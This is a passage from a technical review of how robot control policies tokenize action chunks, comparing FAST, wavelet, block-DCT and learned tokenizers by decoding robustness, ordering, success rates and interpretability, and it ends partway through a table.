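Cutting off the last integer would give the list the right length, but every coefficient after the mistake would still be one place late, which in FAST's order assigns it to the next joint. The shoulder's coefficient would move the elbow, the elbow's would move the wrist, and the last joint's would move the first joint at the next higher frequency. Liu and colleagues think it is better to halt the robot than to execute such a chunk.

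Checking the total doesn't catch every shift. If the policy later picks the token for three zeros where four belong, the total is 224 again. The chunk decodes without an error, but the coefficients between the two mistakes are in the wrong places.

Researchers disagree about how often decoding fails. Liu and colleagues blame undecodable sequences for the unstable behaviour of their FAST policies, which succeeded in only 23.0% of LIBERO trials. Shirai and colleagues report that undecodable chunks are rare. When one occurs, they discard it and query the policy again with the next image. Their policy with a rebuilt FAST vocabulary reached 92.4% on a wider set of LIBERO tasks. The difference may come from the models. Liu and colleagues trained a small four-layer transformer, while Shirai and colleagues fine-tuned a pretrained 3-billion-parameter model, which probably gets the count right more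 often.

*Ordered Action Tokens for Visuomotor Policy Learning* (Liu, Zhao and colleagues, 2026) lists padding, truncation, rejection and constrained decoding as possible repairs. In constrained decoding, the program that picks tokens tracks how many places are left and rules out any token that would overfill them. A permitted token always exists, because the vocabulary includes a token for each single integer. Every finished sequence then decodes, but coefficients can still end up in the wrong places.

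Fixed slots prevent such shifts. If the 37th token always holds the same coefficient, a mistake there gives that coefficient a wrong value but leaves the others in place. Binning has fixed slots, and so does BEAST, a tokenizer that Shirai and colleagues included in their comparison. BEAST describes each joint's motion with five weights, one for each of five smooth curves, so a chunk of 10 steps and 7 dimensions always takes 35 tokens. Its policies succeeded in 91.5% of LIBERO trials, about as often as those with the rebuilt FAST, so fixed slots evidently don't hinder learning. They don't make tokens local, though, since each of BEAST's five curves spans the whole chunk in this configuration.

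A wavelet tokenizer with one token per coefficient would also have fixed slots, but it would need 224 tokens, as many as binning. Leaving out the finest level would reduce that to 112, and leaving out the two finest would reduce it to 56, but the tokenizer would then lose fine detail everywhere, including at the moment of a grasp.

The block layout is a compromise. A token of the wrong length can shift the coefficients after it, but the decoder starts the next block in its proper place when it reaches an end-of-block symbol, so the shift can corrupt at most 8 steps.

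Even with fixed slots, one wrong token can lead to others, because the policy bases later predictions on earlier tokens. In *ActionCodec*, Dong, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this by corrupting one token during generation and letting the policy continue. The decoded motion was least affected when the tokenizer computed each token directly from the actions, without passing information between tokens. Wavelet and DCT coefficients are also computed directly from the actions, so they may share this advantage, but the test covered only learned tokens.

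### Coarse first or time first

Finally, the tokenizer must put the wavelet coefficients in order. It can list them level by level, starting with the overall shape of the movement, or moment by moment, starting with the beginning of the movement.

FAST and OAT both put a chunk's overall shape first. OAT learns this order through nested dropout. During training, it keeps only a random number of a chunk's first tokens, and the decoder has to rebuild the whole chunk from them, which moves the most important information to the front. Liu, Han and colleagues show an example chunk in the conference version whose mean squared error falls from 0.592 with one token to 0.446 with two, 0.038 with four and 0.009 with all eight. Removing nested dropout lowered success on LIBERO from 56.3% to 35.2%. *Wall-OSS-0.5 Technical Report* (2026) describes another learned replacement for FAST, with coarse motion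 in its early levels and fine corrections in its later ones.

These results don't show that coarse-first order beats time order. The ablation compared OAT's order with no imposed order, and the alternative that Pertsch and colleagues rejected for FAST was to finish one joint before starting the next. Whether FAST's order is better than that alternative isn't settled either. When Shirai and colleagues tried both orders with their randomized tokenizer, success rates were equal with all the LIBERO data. With a sixteenth of the data, the success rate was 6.8 percentage points higher when the tokenizer finished one joint at a time.

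One result is weak evidence that time order helps. Liu and colleagues class QueST, an earlier learned tokenizer, as unordered because it doesn't put coarse motion first, but its encoder compresses the chunk along the time axis, so its tokens should roughly follow time. QueST reached 48.2% on LIBERO, compared with 35.2% for OAT without nested dropout. The two encoders differ in other ways, so time order may not explain the gap.

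Putting the tokens in time order lets the robot start moving sooner. Jawaid and colleagues call a tokenizer "streaming" if every initial part of the token sequence determines an initial part of the motion that later tokens cannot change. NAT divides 32 steps into four stretches of 8 and describes each at four levels of detail. The first two stretches share their coarsest token, as do the last two, so the 14 tokens come in groups of 4, 3, 4 and 3.

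The first four tokens give the robot 8 actions, which last 267 milliseconds at 30 Hz, and the policy generates the rest while the robot moves. With a 450-million-parameter model, the first actions were ready after 19 milliseconds. FAST+ took 97.5 milliseconds on average because it has to generate the whole chunk of 6 to 73 tokens first. If the robot will execute only 16 steps, NAT's policy can also stop after seven tokens.

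A full Haar transform can also stream if its coefficients are reordered. For each joint in a 32-step chunk, the list starts with the chunk's average, followed by the differences that cover steps 1 and 2, from coarsest to finest. These six coefficients fix the first two steps, a seventh fixes the next two, and so on. The following counts, also for a 32-step chunk, come from the supports of the coefficients, before any BPE.

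| Transform and order | Coefficients per joint to fix step 1 | To fix steps 1–8 | To fix steps 1–16 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binning, time first | 1 | 8 | 16 |
| Block DCT with 8 steps, time first | 8 | 8 | 16 |
| Haar with five levels, time first | 6 | 10 | 17 |
| Haar with five levels, coarse first | 17 | 20 | 24 |
| Global DCT, any order | 32 | 32 | 32 |

A policy with time-first Haar tokens still has to predict the average of the whole chunk before the robot can move. Separate blocks remove this requirement, but the policy then fixes the first 8 steps before predicting anything about the rest. Separate blocks may also bring back some of the copying that ruined policies with per-step binning, because a joint's average in one block resembles its average in the previous block. Longer blocks should reduce the copying, since the joint moves further between averages, but this is a conjecture.

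Time order also helps to join chunks smoothly. While the policy computes a new chunk, the robot is still executing the last steps of the old one. Jawaid and colleagues encode those steps as the start of the new chunk, keep their tokens fixed and let the policy generate only what follows. NAT's fixed tokens reproduce the old actions approximately. Separate orthonormal blocks would reproduce them exactly if the switch falls on a block border and both chunks measure positions from the same reference point. The coefficients of a decoded block are already whole numbers at the rounding scale, so rounding them again does not change them.

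The block layout combines the two orders by taking the blocks in time order and the coefficients within each block from coarse to fine, much like NAT.

### Chunks that start slightly later

In training data, a chunk that starts at one step shares 31 of its 32 actions with the chunk that starts at the next. The camera images are nearly the same too, so a policy should be easier to train if the two chunks' tokens also agree. Dong and colleagues measure this agreement as the overlap rate. They trained tokenizers with overlap rates of 26%, 40% and 70% by adding a loss that changes how close the codes of neighbouring chunks are.

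Policies learned faster with more overlap. After only 500 training steps, the policy with 70% overlap succeeded in 33.4% of trials on one group of LIBERO tasks, compared with 8.2% with an ordinary learned tokenizer and 2% with FAST. The added loss may have improved the tokens in other ways, so overlap might not explain the whole gain. The early gap shrinks with training. In a full comparison on a larger model, FAST averaged 90.6% on LIBERO and ActionCodec 95.5%.

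For fixed transforms, the effect of starting the chunk one step later can be worked out by hand. The next table shows how many of one joint's 32 values change, assuming a rounding scale of 10 for the transforms and 256 levels for binning.

| Motion | Binning | Haar, five levels | Block DCT, 8 steps | Global DCT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady movement from −1 to 1, continuing at the same speed | 32 | 1 | 4 | 1 |
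| Jump from 0 to 1 at the 22nd step | 1 | 6 | 8 | 28 |

When the joint moves steadily, a later start adds the same amount to every command. This changes only one coefficient in the global DCT and in the full Haar transform, but it changes the average of every block and the value of every bin. When the motion contains a jump, a later start moves the jump by one place in the list of bins but changes nearly every coefficient of the global DCT. Only the full Haar transform changes few coefficients in both cases. After BPE, fewer tokens would stay the same than these counts suggest, because one changed integer can alter the merges around it.

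Blocks have an advantage if the next chunk starts exactly 8 steps later, because its first three blocks then have the same tokens as the last three blocks of the old chunk. Comparing tokens by position would miss this match, since every block has moved forward by one. If commands are relative to the robot's position at the start of the chunk, the block averages change, but the coefficients for movement within each block stay the same.

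Overlap is lowest for tokenizers that add detail by residual quantization, in which each level encodes the error left by the previous levels. Dong and colleagues report rates often below 20%. They therefore train the coarse tokens first and freeze them before adding the finer levels, so that the finer levels cannot change the coarse tokens. With an orthonormal wavelet, adding or dropping a finer level leaves the coarser integers unchanged without staged training, because each coefficient is computed and rounded separately.

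## How trained policies do with local and global tokens

Searches of arXiv and the web in October 2026 found no published study that compares a tokenizer based on Haar or any other wavelet with FAST in an autoregressive robot policy. The searches did not separately cover the MDCT or the block DCT. *Beyond Reconstruction* (Chen, Ji and colleagues, 2026) lists only three fixed tokenizers: binning, FAST and BEAST. BEAST is global with the five B-spline curves that Shirai and colleagues used, but it could be made local by using many curves, so that each covers only part of the chunk.

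The evidence is therefore indirect. It comes from policies with other tokenizers, some of them partly local, and from policies that use wavelets internally but output continuous commands.

### Two global bases and an autoencoder

Yang and colleagues compared the DCT with PCA by training the same 4-billion-parameter vision-language model with each on nine LIBERO tasks. Both versions encoded each 16-step, 7-dimensional action chunk as 14 tokens. The DCT version kept the two lowest-frequency coefficients of each dimension. The PCA version kept the 14 basis shapes that capture the most variance in the demonstrations. Both rounded every coefficient to one of 256 levels and gave it one token, without BPE.

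The DCT policies succeeded in 86.2% of trials and the PCA policies in 83.2%, averaged over three training runs each, even though PCA's reconstruction error was 8% lower. The DCT led by 6.2 and 5.3 percentage points in two runs and trailed by 2.7 in the third. The standard error of the average lead, calculated from these three differences, is about 2.8 points, so the lead could easily be chance. Success rates on single tasks varied far more. On one task, the three DCT policies succeeded in 26%, 56% and 82% of trials. All six policies failed every trial of a tenth task missing from their training data, so the comparison covers only familiar tasks.

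A seventh policy, which accounts for the rest of the study's 3,500 trials, used an autoencoder, a small neural network that compresses each chunk to 14 numbers. The autoencoder's reconstruction error was 42% below the DCT's. The policy succeeded in 82.7% of trials, compared with 86.2% for the DCT and 80.0% for PCA with the same random seed.

Yang and colleagues suggest that DCT tokens are easier to predict. They measured the entropy of the tokens at each position, which is higher when the values are more varied. It averaged 5.92 bits for the DCT and 6.67 for PCA. PCA's tokens look like coefficients with a bell-shaped distribution, which have an entropy of about 6.7 bits when rounded in this way. The gripper may explain most of the gap. The DCT reserves two of its 14 tokens for the gripper, which usually stays open or closed for a whole chunk. If those two tokens had 1.4 bits of entropy each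 and the other 12 had the same entropy as PCA's, the average would match the DCT's.

The policy itself benefits less because it also predicts from the images and earlier tokens. On one task, its loss was 4.93 bits per token with the DCT and 5.07 with PCA, but with the same seed, the PCA policy succeeded in 96% of trials and the DCT policy in 90%.

Perturbation gain, another of their measures, is the change in the decoded motion when one token moves by a few levels, divided by the number of levels. It was 0.034 for both the DCT and PCA and 0.043 for the autoencoder, so the same small token error changes the robot's motion about 28% more with the autoencoder. Perturbation gain would hardly distinguish a local transform from a global one, because a given error changes the motion by the same total amount in any orthonormal basis.

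Yang and colleagues did not train policies with only four levels (2 bits) per coefficient, so nobody knows whether the DCT's lower reconstruction error at that precision would lead to higher success rates. A fixed basis may transfer better to new data. When they applied a PCA basis fitted to one group of LIBERO tasks to another, LIBERO-Goal, the DCT's error was 23 to 42% lower than PCA's with 7 or 14 coefficients, although PCA did better with 21 or 28. Wavelets are also fixed, so they might share this advantage.

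These results are a reason not to choose a basis by reconstruction error alone. They don't show whether local basis shapes help, because the shapes in both the DCT and PCA span the whole chunk. Fourteen tokens are also too few to store much local detail. With two coefficients per dimension, a Haar tokenizer could store only the average of each half of the chunk.

Chen and colleagues found a similar pattern across 22 learned tokenizers. On three simulated tasks, tokenizers with high reconstruction error always led to poor policies, while those with low error led to both good and poor ones. Among tokenizers that add detail by residual quantization, higher error even went with somewhat higher success (rank correlations of 0.35 to 0.50). The tolerable error depended on the task. When Chen and colleagues added noise to the actions of a working policy, lifting an object remained reliable at noise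 levels well above those at which two other tasks began to fail.

In one study, trained policies routinely produced token sequences that never occurred in the encoded demonstrations. Ordinary training doesn't limit how bad the decoded motion can be for such sequences, and reconstruction error doesn't measure this risk. Fixed transforms, local or global, limit the error from a slightly wrong token, provided that each token stands for one coefficient and neighbouring tokens stand for neighbouring values. BPE tokens don't have this property, because two tokens with adjacent numbers can decode to unrelated coefficients.

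A policy can evidently do well without local tokens. In *ReAT*, Zhan, Li and colleagues (2026) built a tokenizer in which every token refines the whole chunk by encoding the error left after decoding the tokens before it. Across 19 simulated and real tasks, their policies with 8 tokens per chunk succeeded more often than the alternatives they tested.

### NAT, a learned relative of a wavelet tokenizer

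NAT, the streaming tokenizer by Jawaid and colleagues, is the learned tokenizer most similar to a wavelet tokenizer. In the version they compared with FAST, an encoder turns 32 steps into eight vectors, one for every 4 steps. The first level averages each pair of neighbouring vectors, rounds the average to one of a fixed set of codes and subtracts the rounded result from both vectors. Three more levels in turn round what remains of each vector. This gives 4 + 8 + 8 + 8 = 28 tokens, which NAT lists in time order.

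The first level works much like one round of a Haar transform, except that NAT then stores a remainder for both vectors in each pair instead of a single difference. NAT's last three levels also add precision without becoming finer in time.

NAT's decoder is causal. It computes each stretch of the chunk from that stretch's own vector and the ones before it, so a token can change the actions in its own stretch and later ones, but not earlier ones. An error in the first token can affect all 32 steps, while an error in the last affects only the final four. A block-DCT or fine Haar coefficient changes only the actions in its own stretch.

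Encoding isn't strictly causal either. Each of the coarsest tokens averages two vectors, so the first token of a demonstration depends on the first eight steps. The policy must predict that token before the robot can take the first four.

In the main comparison, Jawaid and colleagues trained one policy per tokenizer on four simulated benchmarks combined. NAT's policy averaged 47.0% success and FAST's 43.4%, with token sequences of nearly equal length. FAST was slightly ahead on one benchmark, Meta-World (39.4% against 38.2%), where the commands fill only about a fifth of the normalized range and FAST's greater precision probably helps. With policies trained only on LIBERO-Long, a set of ten long tasks, NAT reached 77.9% and FAST 66.2%, despite NAT's higher reconstruction error. The confidence intervals for these figures are only about two points either way, but they come from four evaluation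 seeds and seem to leave out the variation between training runs.

NAT and FAST differ in too many ways to attribute the gap between them to locality. NAT's codes are learned, each token combines all seven dimensions, and every sequence has the right length. Jawaid and colleagues tested causality separately. When they let the encoder and decoder also use later steps, success on LIBERO-Long was 77.5%, compared with 75.8% for the causal version, a difference within the margin of error. This published result comes closest to testing locality, since it varies how far a token's effect can reach. But even in the causal version a token can affect everything after it, so the test only compares effects on later steps with effects in both directions.

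They also varied the number of levels. Success was 12.9% with one level, 56.3% with two, 75.8% with four and 74.9% with eight. The number of tokens also increased, from 8 with one level to 60 with eight, so the gain may come from the additional information rather than the additional time scales.

Another sweep changed how many steps a token covers at each level. Some of its layouts halve the stretch from one level to the next, as a wavelet does:

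| Steps per token, from the first level to the last | Tokens per chunk | Success on LIBERO-Long |
|---|---|---|
| 8, 4, 4, 4 | 28 | 76.6% |
| 16, 8, 8, 8 | 14 | 73.3% |
| 16, 8, 4 | 14 | 65.1% |
| 32, 16, 8, 4 | 15 | 61.1% |
| 32, 16, 8, 4, 2 | 31 | 70.2% |
| 32, 16, 8, 4, 2, 1 | 63 | 67.6% |

At 14 tokens, the wavelet-like layout did 8 points worse than the layout with three tokens for each 8-step stretch. Even with 63 tokens, a wavelet-like layout still did worse. This is only moderate evidence against wavelet tokenizers, because they can use far more bits for the coarse coefficients, which are usually the largest, than this sweep allowed. Every token in the sweep comes from a list of 512 codes, so it carries at most 9 bits for all seven dimensions, whether it covers one step or 32. At FAST's rounding scale, the average of a 32-step chunk can take almost 7 bits for one dimension alone.

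NAT's time order had one measurable benefit. Starting each new chunk with fixed tokens for the actions still under way reduced the average jump between chunks in each arm dimension from 0.126 to 0.065, on a scale from −1 to 1.

The choice of tokenizer mattered much less when the robot didn't act through tokens. After similar pretraining, a VLA with NAT tokens averaged 61.4% over four benchmarks, and one with FAST+ tokens averaged 37.4%. Jawaid and colleagues then added a flow-matching head, which outputs continuous actions, and trained both models further. The averages rose to 73.6% with NAT and 71.4% with FAST+. Any benefits of a local transform may likewise be small in VLAs that use tokens only as a training target.

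### Fourier windows in an audio-style tokenizer

NAT grew out of *NAC* (Jawaid and Xiang, 2026), an earlier tokenizer that used windowed frequencies directly. *NAC* adapted a neural audio codec whose decoder predicts the strength and phase of each frequency in a series of short windows. An inverse short-time Fourier transform turns these predictions into actions. On the same ten long LIBERO tasks, this output stage had a 48.3% success rate, compared with 42.1% for a plain linear layer.

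This is weak support for local frequency components, because the Fourier transform comes after the tokens, which are learned codes with no fixed frequency. NAC also interleaves all the action dimensions into one signal, with the first dimension at step 1 just before the second dimension at step 1. Neighbouring samples usually belong to different joints, so a frequency in this signal isn't a frequency of any one joint's motion.

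The advantage also disappeared in NAT, where the Fourier stage gave 75.6% and a linear layer 75.8%. The earlier result may have depended on the training loss. NAC's figures for the Fourier stage are identical to those it reports for a loss on spectrograms, and such a loss could favour an output stage that works with spectra.

A failed NAC variant shows why timing matters. Jawaid and Xiang trained it to match only the strengths of the frequencies, not their phases, which determine where in the signal a feature occurs. They also removed the adversarial network that penalizes unrealistic output. The reconstructed action dimensions became misaligned, the gripper command was lost, and the policy never succeeded.

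The two studies rank NAC and FAST in opposite orders. In the first, NAC succeeded in 49.7% of trials on the ten tasks and FAST in 38.0%. In the second, FAST reached 66.2% and NAC 57.8%. The second study used larger policies, larger vocabularies and tokenizers trained on data from other robots, and its NAC used 28 tokens per chunk instead of 12. A new wavelet tokenizer would therefore need its own FAST baseline, trained under the same conditions, because a published success rate could be off by more than the difference between the two tokenizers.

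### Wavelets inside continuous policies

Two unrelated groups named their policies Wavelet Policy, but neither policy predicts wavelet coefficients as tokens. *Towards a Unified Understanding of Robot Manipulation* (2025), a survey, lists one of the two policies among frequency-based methods and describes its wavelet as a way to capture both long-term behaviour and fine local motion.

*Wavelet Policy* (Huang, Yuan and colleagues, 2025) uses a network structured as a lifting scheme, with learned networks in place of the fixed predict and update rules. The network separates a sequence of observations into coarse and fine streams, converts each stream into features for actions, and merges the streams. Both streams keep the full length of the sequence, whereas an ordinary wavelet transform halves the length at each level.

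They put this network into two existing policies and trained each version three times. In a diffusion policy, success rose from 94.2% to 95.8% on Push-T and from 44.0% to 49.7% on a two-robot transport task with demonstrations of mixed quality. In Behavior Transformer, an earlier policy for imitating varied demonstrations, success rose from 57.8% to 79.3% on a pushing task but hardly changed on several others.

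Huang and colleagues also tried fixed wavelets in place of the learned rules. In a simulated kitchen, the robot handled four objects in 33.9% of trials with the learned rules, 26.5% with Haar and 22.5% with a smoother wavelet, Daubechies 2. The results varied by 7 to 8 percentage points between runs, so it is uncertain whether Haar is better than Daubechies 2. Even if it is, that wouldn't conflict with the preference for smooth wavelets in motion compression, because this network applies wavelets to features of observations and not to joint angles.

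Causality made a much larger difference here than in NAT. When the network could use later observations, the share of trials in which the robot handled at least one object fell from 95.3% to 49.4%. The next observation largely reveals which action the robot just took, so a network trained with access to it can rely on information that is missing when the robot acts. NAT's tokenizer doesn't have this problem because it encodes complete chunks of actions and doesn't take observations as input.

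Yang, Dong and colleagues (2025), in their own *Wavelet Policy*, apply a three-level wavelet transform to the network's internal representation of the coming actions, which has one vector per future step. Separate decoders process the coarse part and the three levels of detail. An inverse transform combines their outputs, and a last stage turns the result into continuous commands. These are the final success rates on four simulated tasks, averaged over ten training runs:

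| Task | Wavelet Policy | Best of five other policies |
|---|---|---|
| Transfer a cube | 99.1% | 96.2% |
| Two-armed insertion | 92.2% | 76.3% |
| Transfer a cube and stack it | 78.4% | 68.7% |
| Stack two blocks | 80.4% | 56.9% |

The insertion result is puzzling because the same comparison gives only 88.4% for contact, which should come before insertion. On six real tasks, with ten trials each, the policy averaged 73% and ACT, the chunk-predicting policy by Zhao and colleagues, averaged 57%.

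The policy also has a new memory of the static background, so its lead could come from that or from the wavelet. A fine-tuning test gives more specific evidence about the wavelet. After training on the cube transfer, the policy learned the version with stacking more efficiently than a variant without the wavelet transform. Its decoders for the two finest levels changed the most, while the coarse ones changed relatively little. Separate time scales may therefore let a network learn new detail without relearning the broad movement. A global DCT also separates slow movement from fast detail, as in Causal Spectral Policy, so this result doesn't show that the detail has to be local in time.

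### An experiment that would isolate locality

Comparing FAST directly with a Haar tokenizer wouldn't isolate the effect of locality, because the two would keep different detail and produce sequences of different lengths. The following untested design holds both constant and varies how many steps each coefficient covers.

The tokenizer cuts a 32-step chunk into four 8-step blocks, applies a DCT to each arm dimension within each block and keeps the four lowest-frequency coefficients. In the dart test by Cao and colleagues, half of the coefficients were enough to land the dart near the centre, although they used a DCT over 64 steps. Replaying demonstrations rebuilt from the kept coefficients, as they did, would test whether the 8-step blocks also keep enough detail.

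Write c(b, k) for coefficient k of block b, with b from 0 to 3. A local version of the tokenizer uses these coefficients as they are. A scrambled version replaces them with

g(j, k) = ½ · ( c(0, k) + c(1, k) + c(2, k) + c(3, k) ) − c(j, k)

for j from 0 to 3. A concentrated version instead applies a 4-point DCT to the same four numbers. Both operations are rotations, so the decoder can undo them exactly. All three versions therefore keep the same detail before rounding, use the same number of coefficients and have the same limit on total rounding error.

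Each scrambled coefficient depends equally on all four blocks, but a stationary joint produces four equal numbers, as it does in the local version. The local and scrambled versions therefore differ in locality but not in how well they concentrate steady positions. Comparing the scrambled version with the concentrated one measures the value of that concentration. The next table shows the four block averages (k = 0) for two simple motions, calculated by hand at a rounding scale of 10.

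| Version | Steps per coefficient | Holding still at 1 | At 0 for 24 steps, then at 1 for 8 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local | 8 | 28, 28, 28, 28 | 0, 0, 0, 28 |
| Scrambled | 32 | 28, 28, 28, 28 | 14, 14, 14, −14 |
| Concentrated | 32 | 57, 0, 0, 0 | 14, −18, 14, −8 |

Each coefficient would get one token, without BPE. Every version should use the same gripper tokens, so that gripper encoding alone can't explain a difference in results. If the gripper only opens and closes, its eight commands in a block have 2⁸ = 256 possible patterns, so a single token can record them exactly. With six arm dimensions, a chunk would take 6 × 16 + 4 = 100 tokens.

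These three versions would all list their arm coefficients from low k to high. A fourth would use the local coefficients but list each block in full before starting the next, to test whether time order helps.

Apart from small differences in rounding, all four versions contain the same information, so an ideal policy would do equally well with each. A real policy can usually predict the first steps of a chunk better than the last. In the scrambled version, its uncertainty about the last block affects every coefficient and can make the first steps less accurate too. If locality helps for this reason, the local version's lead should be largest when the robot executes only 8 steps before the next query and smaller when it executes all 32.

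Any benefit would be limited to policies with long chunks. Chen and colleagues found that moderate chunk lengths worked best and mostly used 8 steps, and at that length a single 8-step block covers the whole chunk.

The experiment would need many training runs. The DCT's lead over PCA varied between runs with a standard deviation of about 4.9 points. If the variation here were similar, a 3-point difference would need about 11 runs per version to reach twice its standard error, and a 5-point difference would need about four. Eleven runs of each of the four versions would produce 44 policies. Evaluation took roughly 16 GPU-hours per policy in the DCT and PCA study, so testing all 44 would take about 700 GPU-hours, not counting training. Smaller policies would need less compute and may be adequate. In Jawaid and colleagues' tests, a policy with 81 million parameters reached 75.5% on LIBERO-Long,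 compared with 75.8% for one twice as large.

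## What one local coefficient tells an inspector

Even if local and global tokens controlled robots equally well, local ones might make a policy easier to inspect. An engineer investigating why a robot dropped a cup has to connect the policy's output to moments in the motion, and so does a program that checks each chunk before the robot executes it. Locality matters least for reading what the policy commanded, more for changing a coefficient to see what happens, and most for finding out how confident the policy was about a particular moment.

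### From a coefficient to a movement

A Haar detail coefficient is easy to put into words because it is a scaled difference between two averages. If a detail coefficient c covers 2n steps, then

(average of the last n values) − (average of the first n values) = c · √(2/n)

With position commands, this is how much higher the joint's average commanded position is in the second interval than in the first. Suppose a finest-level coefficient rounds to the integer 3 at a rounding scale of 10. Then c is about 0.3 and n is 1, so the commanded position rises by about 0.42 in normalized units from one step to the next. Multiplying that by half the distance between the joint's 1st and 99th percentiles converts it to radians.

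With velocity commands, the same coefficient measures a difference in average velocity, and the average velocity of the whole chunk times its duration gives the net displacement. Suppose a joint's normalized range of −1 to 1 corresponds to −1 to 1 radian per second. If the average coefficient of a 32-step chunk is 28 after scaling by 10 and rounding, the average velocity is 2.8/√32, or about 0.5 radians per second. At 50 Hz the chunk lasts 640 milliseconds, so the joint should turn by about 0.32 radians, or 18 degrees. If the robot executes only the first half of the chunk, the displacement also depends on the coarsest detail coefficient, which measures the difference between the average velocities of the two halves.

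A tokenizer can also convert increments into positions before encoding them. In ReAT, a tokenizer by Zhan and colleagues, each token refines the whole chunk. ReAT adds up the hand's small translation commands, starting from zero in each chunk, and encodes the running totals. On ten long LIBERO tasks, this raised success from 56.8% to 71.2%, although the same change improved OAT by only about one point. A Haar transform of such totals would compare average positions, measured from the start of the chunk.

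Each coefficient describes one action dimension, so it rarely corresponds to a whole gesture. Lifting a cup can involve every joint in the arm, and the effect of a shoulder movement on the hand depends on the angle of the elbow. Gripper movements are the easiest to interpret because opening and closing need only one dimension.

### A gripper that closes at the 22nd step

Suppose a 32-step chunk at 50 Hz keeps the gripper open (−1) for 21 steps and closed (1) from the 22nd step onwards. Only six of its 32 Haar coefficients are nonzero. This table lists them, calculated by hand at a rounding scale of 10:

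| Steps compared | Time within the chunk | Rise in average position | Rounded coefficient |
|---|---|---|---|
| 21 and 22 | 400–440 ms | 2 | 14 |
| 21–22 and 23–24 | 400–480 ms | 1 | 10 |
| 17–20 and 21–24 | 320–480 ms | 1.5 | 21 |
| 17–24 and 25–32 | 320–640 ms | 1.25 | 25 |
| 1–16 and 17–32 | 0–640 ms | 1.375 | 39 |
| None (average of the chunk, −0.31) | 0–640 ms | – | −18 |

An inspector can read the finest coefficient by itself. A rise of 2 covers the gripper's whole range, so the command goes from fully open to fully closed within those 40 milliseconds. Other coefficients determine whether the gripper stays closed.

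The coarsest detail coefficient only shows that the gripper is more closed, on average, in the second half of the chunk than in the first. A gripper that closed at the 12th step would produce the same coefficient, 39. An inspector who already knows that the gripper closes exactly once can calculate from the average of −0.31 alone that it is closed for 11 of the 32 steps. The same calculation works with a DCT, whose first coefficient is also the average.

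DCT coefficient 24, in the middle of the finest Haar coefficients' frequency band, measures a cosine at 18.75 Hz. Here it rounds to 2, which means the gripper command contains a small amount of 18.75 Hz oscillation throughout the chunk. The coefficient would be the same if the gripper closed at the 6th, 8th, 14th, 16th, 24th, 30th or 32nd step. To find the correct step, the inspector has to combine it with other coefficients, of which 30 are nonzero.

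The Haar reading depends on where the pairs of steps begin. If the gripper closes one step later, the change falls between two pairs, all the finest coefficients are zero, and the six values become 0, 20, 14, 30, 35 and −21. The inspector then needs both the 20 and the zero finest coefficients below it to find exactly when the gripper closed.

### Changing a coefficient

Setting the finest Haar gripper coefficient in a finished chunk to zero leaves the gripper half closed at steps 21 and 22 and changes nothing else. Setting DCT coefficient 24 to zero changes all 32 commands by between 0.02 and 0.05. But making the gripper close one step later means changing all six nonzero Haar coefficients or most of the DCT coefficients, whereas binning needs only one new token.

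Editing a token while the policy is still generating the chunk is a different experiment, because the policy bases its later tokens on the edited one. Chan and Kao did this on a real arm, forcing tokens to steer π0-FAST. They took the tokens from 10-step chunks in which constant joint velocities moved the hand in the chosen direction.

Two forced tokens reliably sent the arm to the intended block, but forcing more made the movement worse. The straight-line distance to the block was 66% of the distance the hand travelled with two forced tokens, 60% with four and 56% with six. The arm also tended to overshoot. With six forced tokens, it reached the intended block in 94% of trials.

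Chan and Kao attribute the weaker effect of later tokens to their higher frequencies, but their result doesn't show how much influence high-frequency tokens have. When the steering signal keeps a joint's velocity constant throughout the chunk, every DCT coefficient except the first is zero, so their later windows must have forced either zeros or the averages of the remaining dimensions. Those windows contained no fast movement that could have steered the arm.

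Steering is still useful in practice. Chan and Kao tested two instructions for which π0-FAST always picked up the wrong object, and raised success from 0% to 100% by forcing fewer than a quarter of the tokens. In a study with seven users, keyboard steering raised success from 10.0% to 72.5% on a task where the robot had to put a toy banana in a drawer and close it. On a task where it had to swap two sponges, the score, which included credit for partial progress, rose from 16.7% to 93.8%. The users supplied knowledge the policy lacked, such as which sponge to move next, so these gains don't measure how well anyone could read the tokens.

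All of these edits set the direction of a whole chunk. With separate 8-step blocks in time order, a user could force a leftward movement in the second block only, keep the first block as the policy generated it, and let the policy complete the rest. FAST has no equivalent, because confining a movement to 8 steps requires setting coefficients of every frequency. Chan and Kao didn't test block tokens, so it is unknown whether a policy would continue sensibly after such an edit.

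### Tokens that correct a draft

In ReAT, each token instead corrects a draft of the chunk. The encoder starts from an empty draft, compares it with the demonstration and encodes the remaining error as one token. The decoder uses that token to update the draft, and the process repeats up to eight times. An inspector can measure a token's contribution by subtracting the draft before it from the draft after it.

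The same ReAT token can move the arm differently in different chunks, because the decoder receives the current draft along with the token. A Haar coefficient of 14 for steps 21 and 22, by contrast, always changes those two commands by the same amounts. ReAT's corrections can also change any of the 32 steps, although its training includes a small penalty on corrections that are spread out in time.

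On LIBERO, one ReAT policy succeeded in 36.2% of trials with two tokens per chunk, 66.4% with four, 68.4% with six and 71.2% with eight. When Zhan and colleagues encoded the whole demonstration once, without comparing it with each draft, success with eight tokens fell to 60.2%. On a real arm, ReAT stacked buckets in 14 of 20 trials and OAT in 8. Tokens can therefore have a measurable role and support good control without being local, but an inspector must decode the drafts to find out when a ReAT token affects the motion.

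### Where a policy's confidence appears

Token probabilities are a natural measure of a policy's confidence. *Enabling VLA Action Self-Verification via VLM Token Probability Bucketing* (Zhao, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses them to choose between movements. In its method, TokenPB, a flow-matching network proposes 16 action chunks. The tokenizer converts each into FAST tokens written as ordinary numbers, and the vision-language model calculates their probability given the images and the instruction. The robot executes the chunk with the highest average token log-probability.

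Choosing among 16 chunks raised one model's success rate on LIBERO from 93.9% to 96.8%. On four real tasks scored with partial credit, the average gain across three models was 17.1 points. In another test, all but one of the candidates had added noise, and TokenPB picked the clean one almost every time once the noise reached 10%.

TokenPB needs only one score per chunk, so it can work with FAST's global coefficients. Time-local tokens didn't do better in its results either. Success was 93.0% with per-step bins as special tokens and 94.4% with ordinary FAST tokens. When both were written as text, success was 94.9% with bins and 96.8% with FAST. Each figure seems to come from a single training run.

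An inspector may want to know which moment a low score refers to. *INSIGHT* (2025), which uses token probabilities from π0-FAST to decide when a robot should ask for help, notes that individual tokens don't correspond to individual actions in the chunk. A full Haar transform may not help, even though a wavelet tokenizer seems the natural remedy.

Suppose the policy gives equal probability to closing the gripper at the 22nd step and at the 26th, and is certain about everything else. Once it has generated a token that differs between the two options, the rest of the gripper's motion is determined. The uncertainty therefore appears at the first such token and nowhere else:

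| Tokenizer and order | First gripper token that differs |
|---|---|
| Binning, time first | Step 22 |
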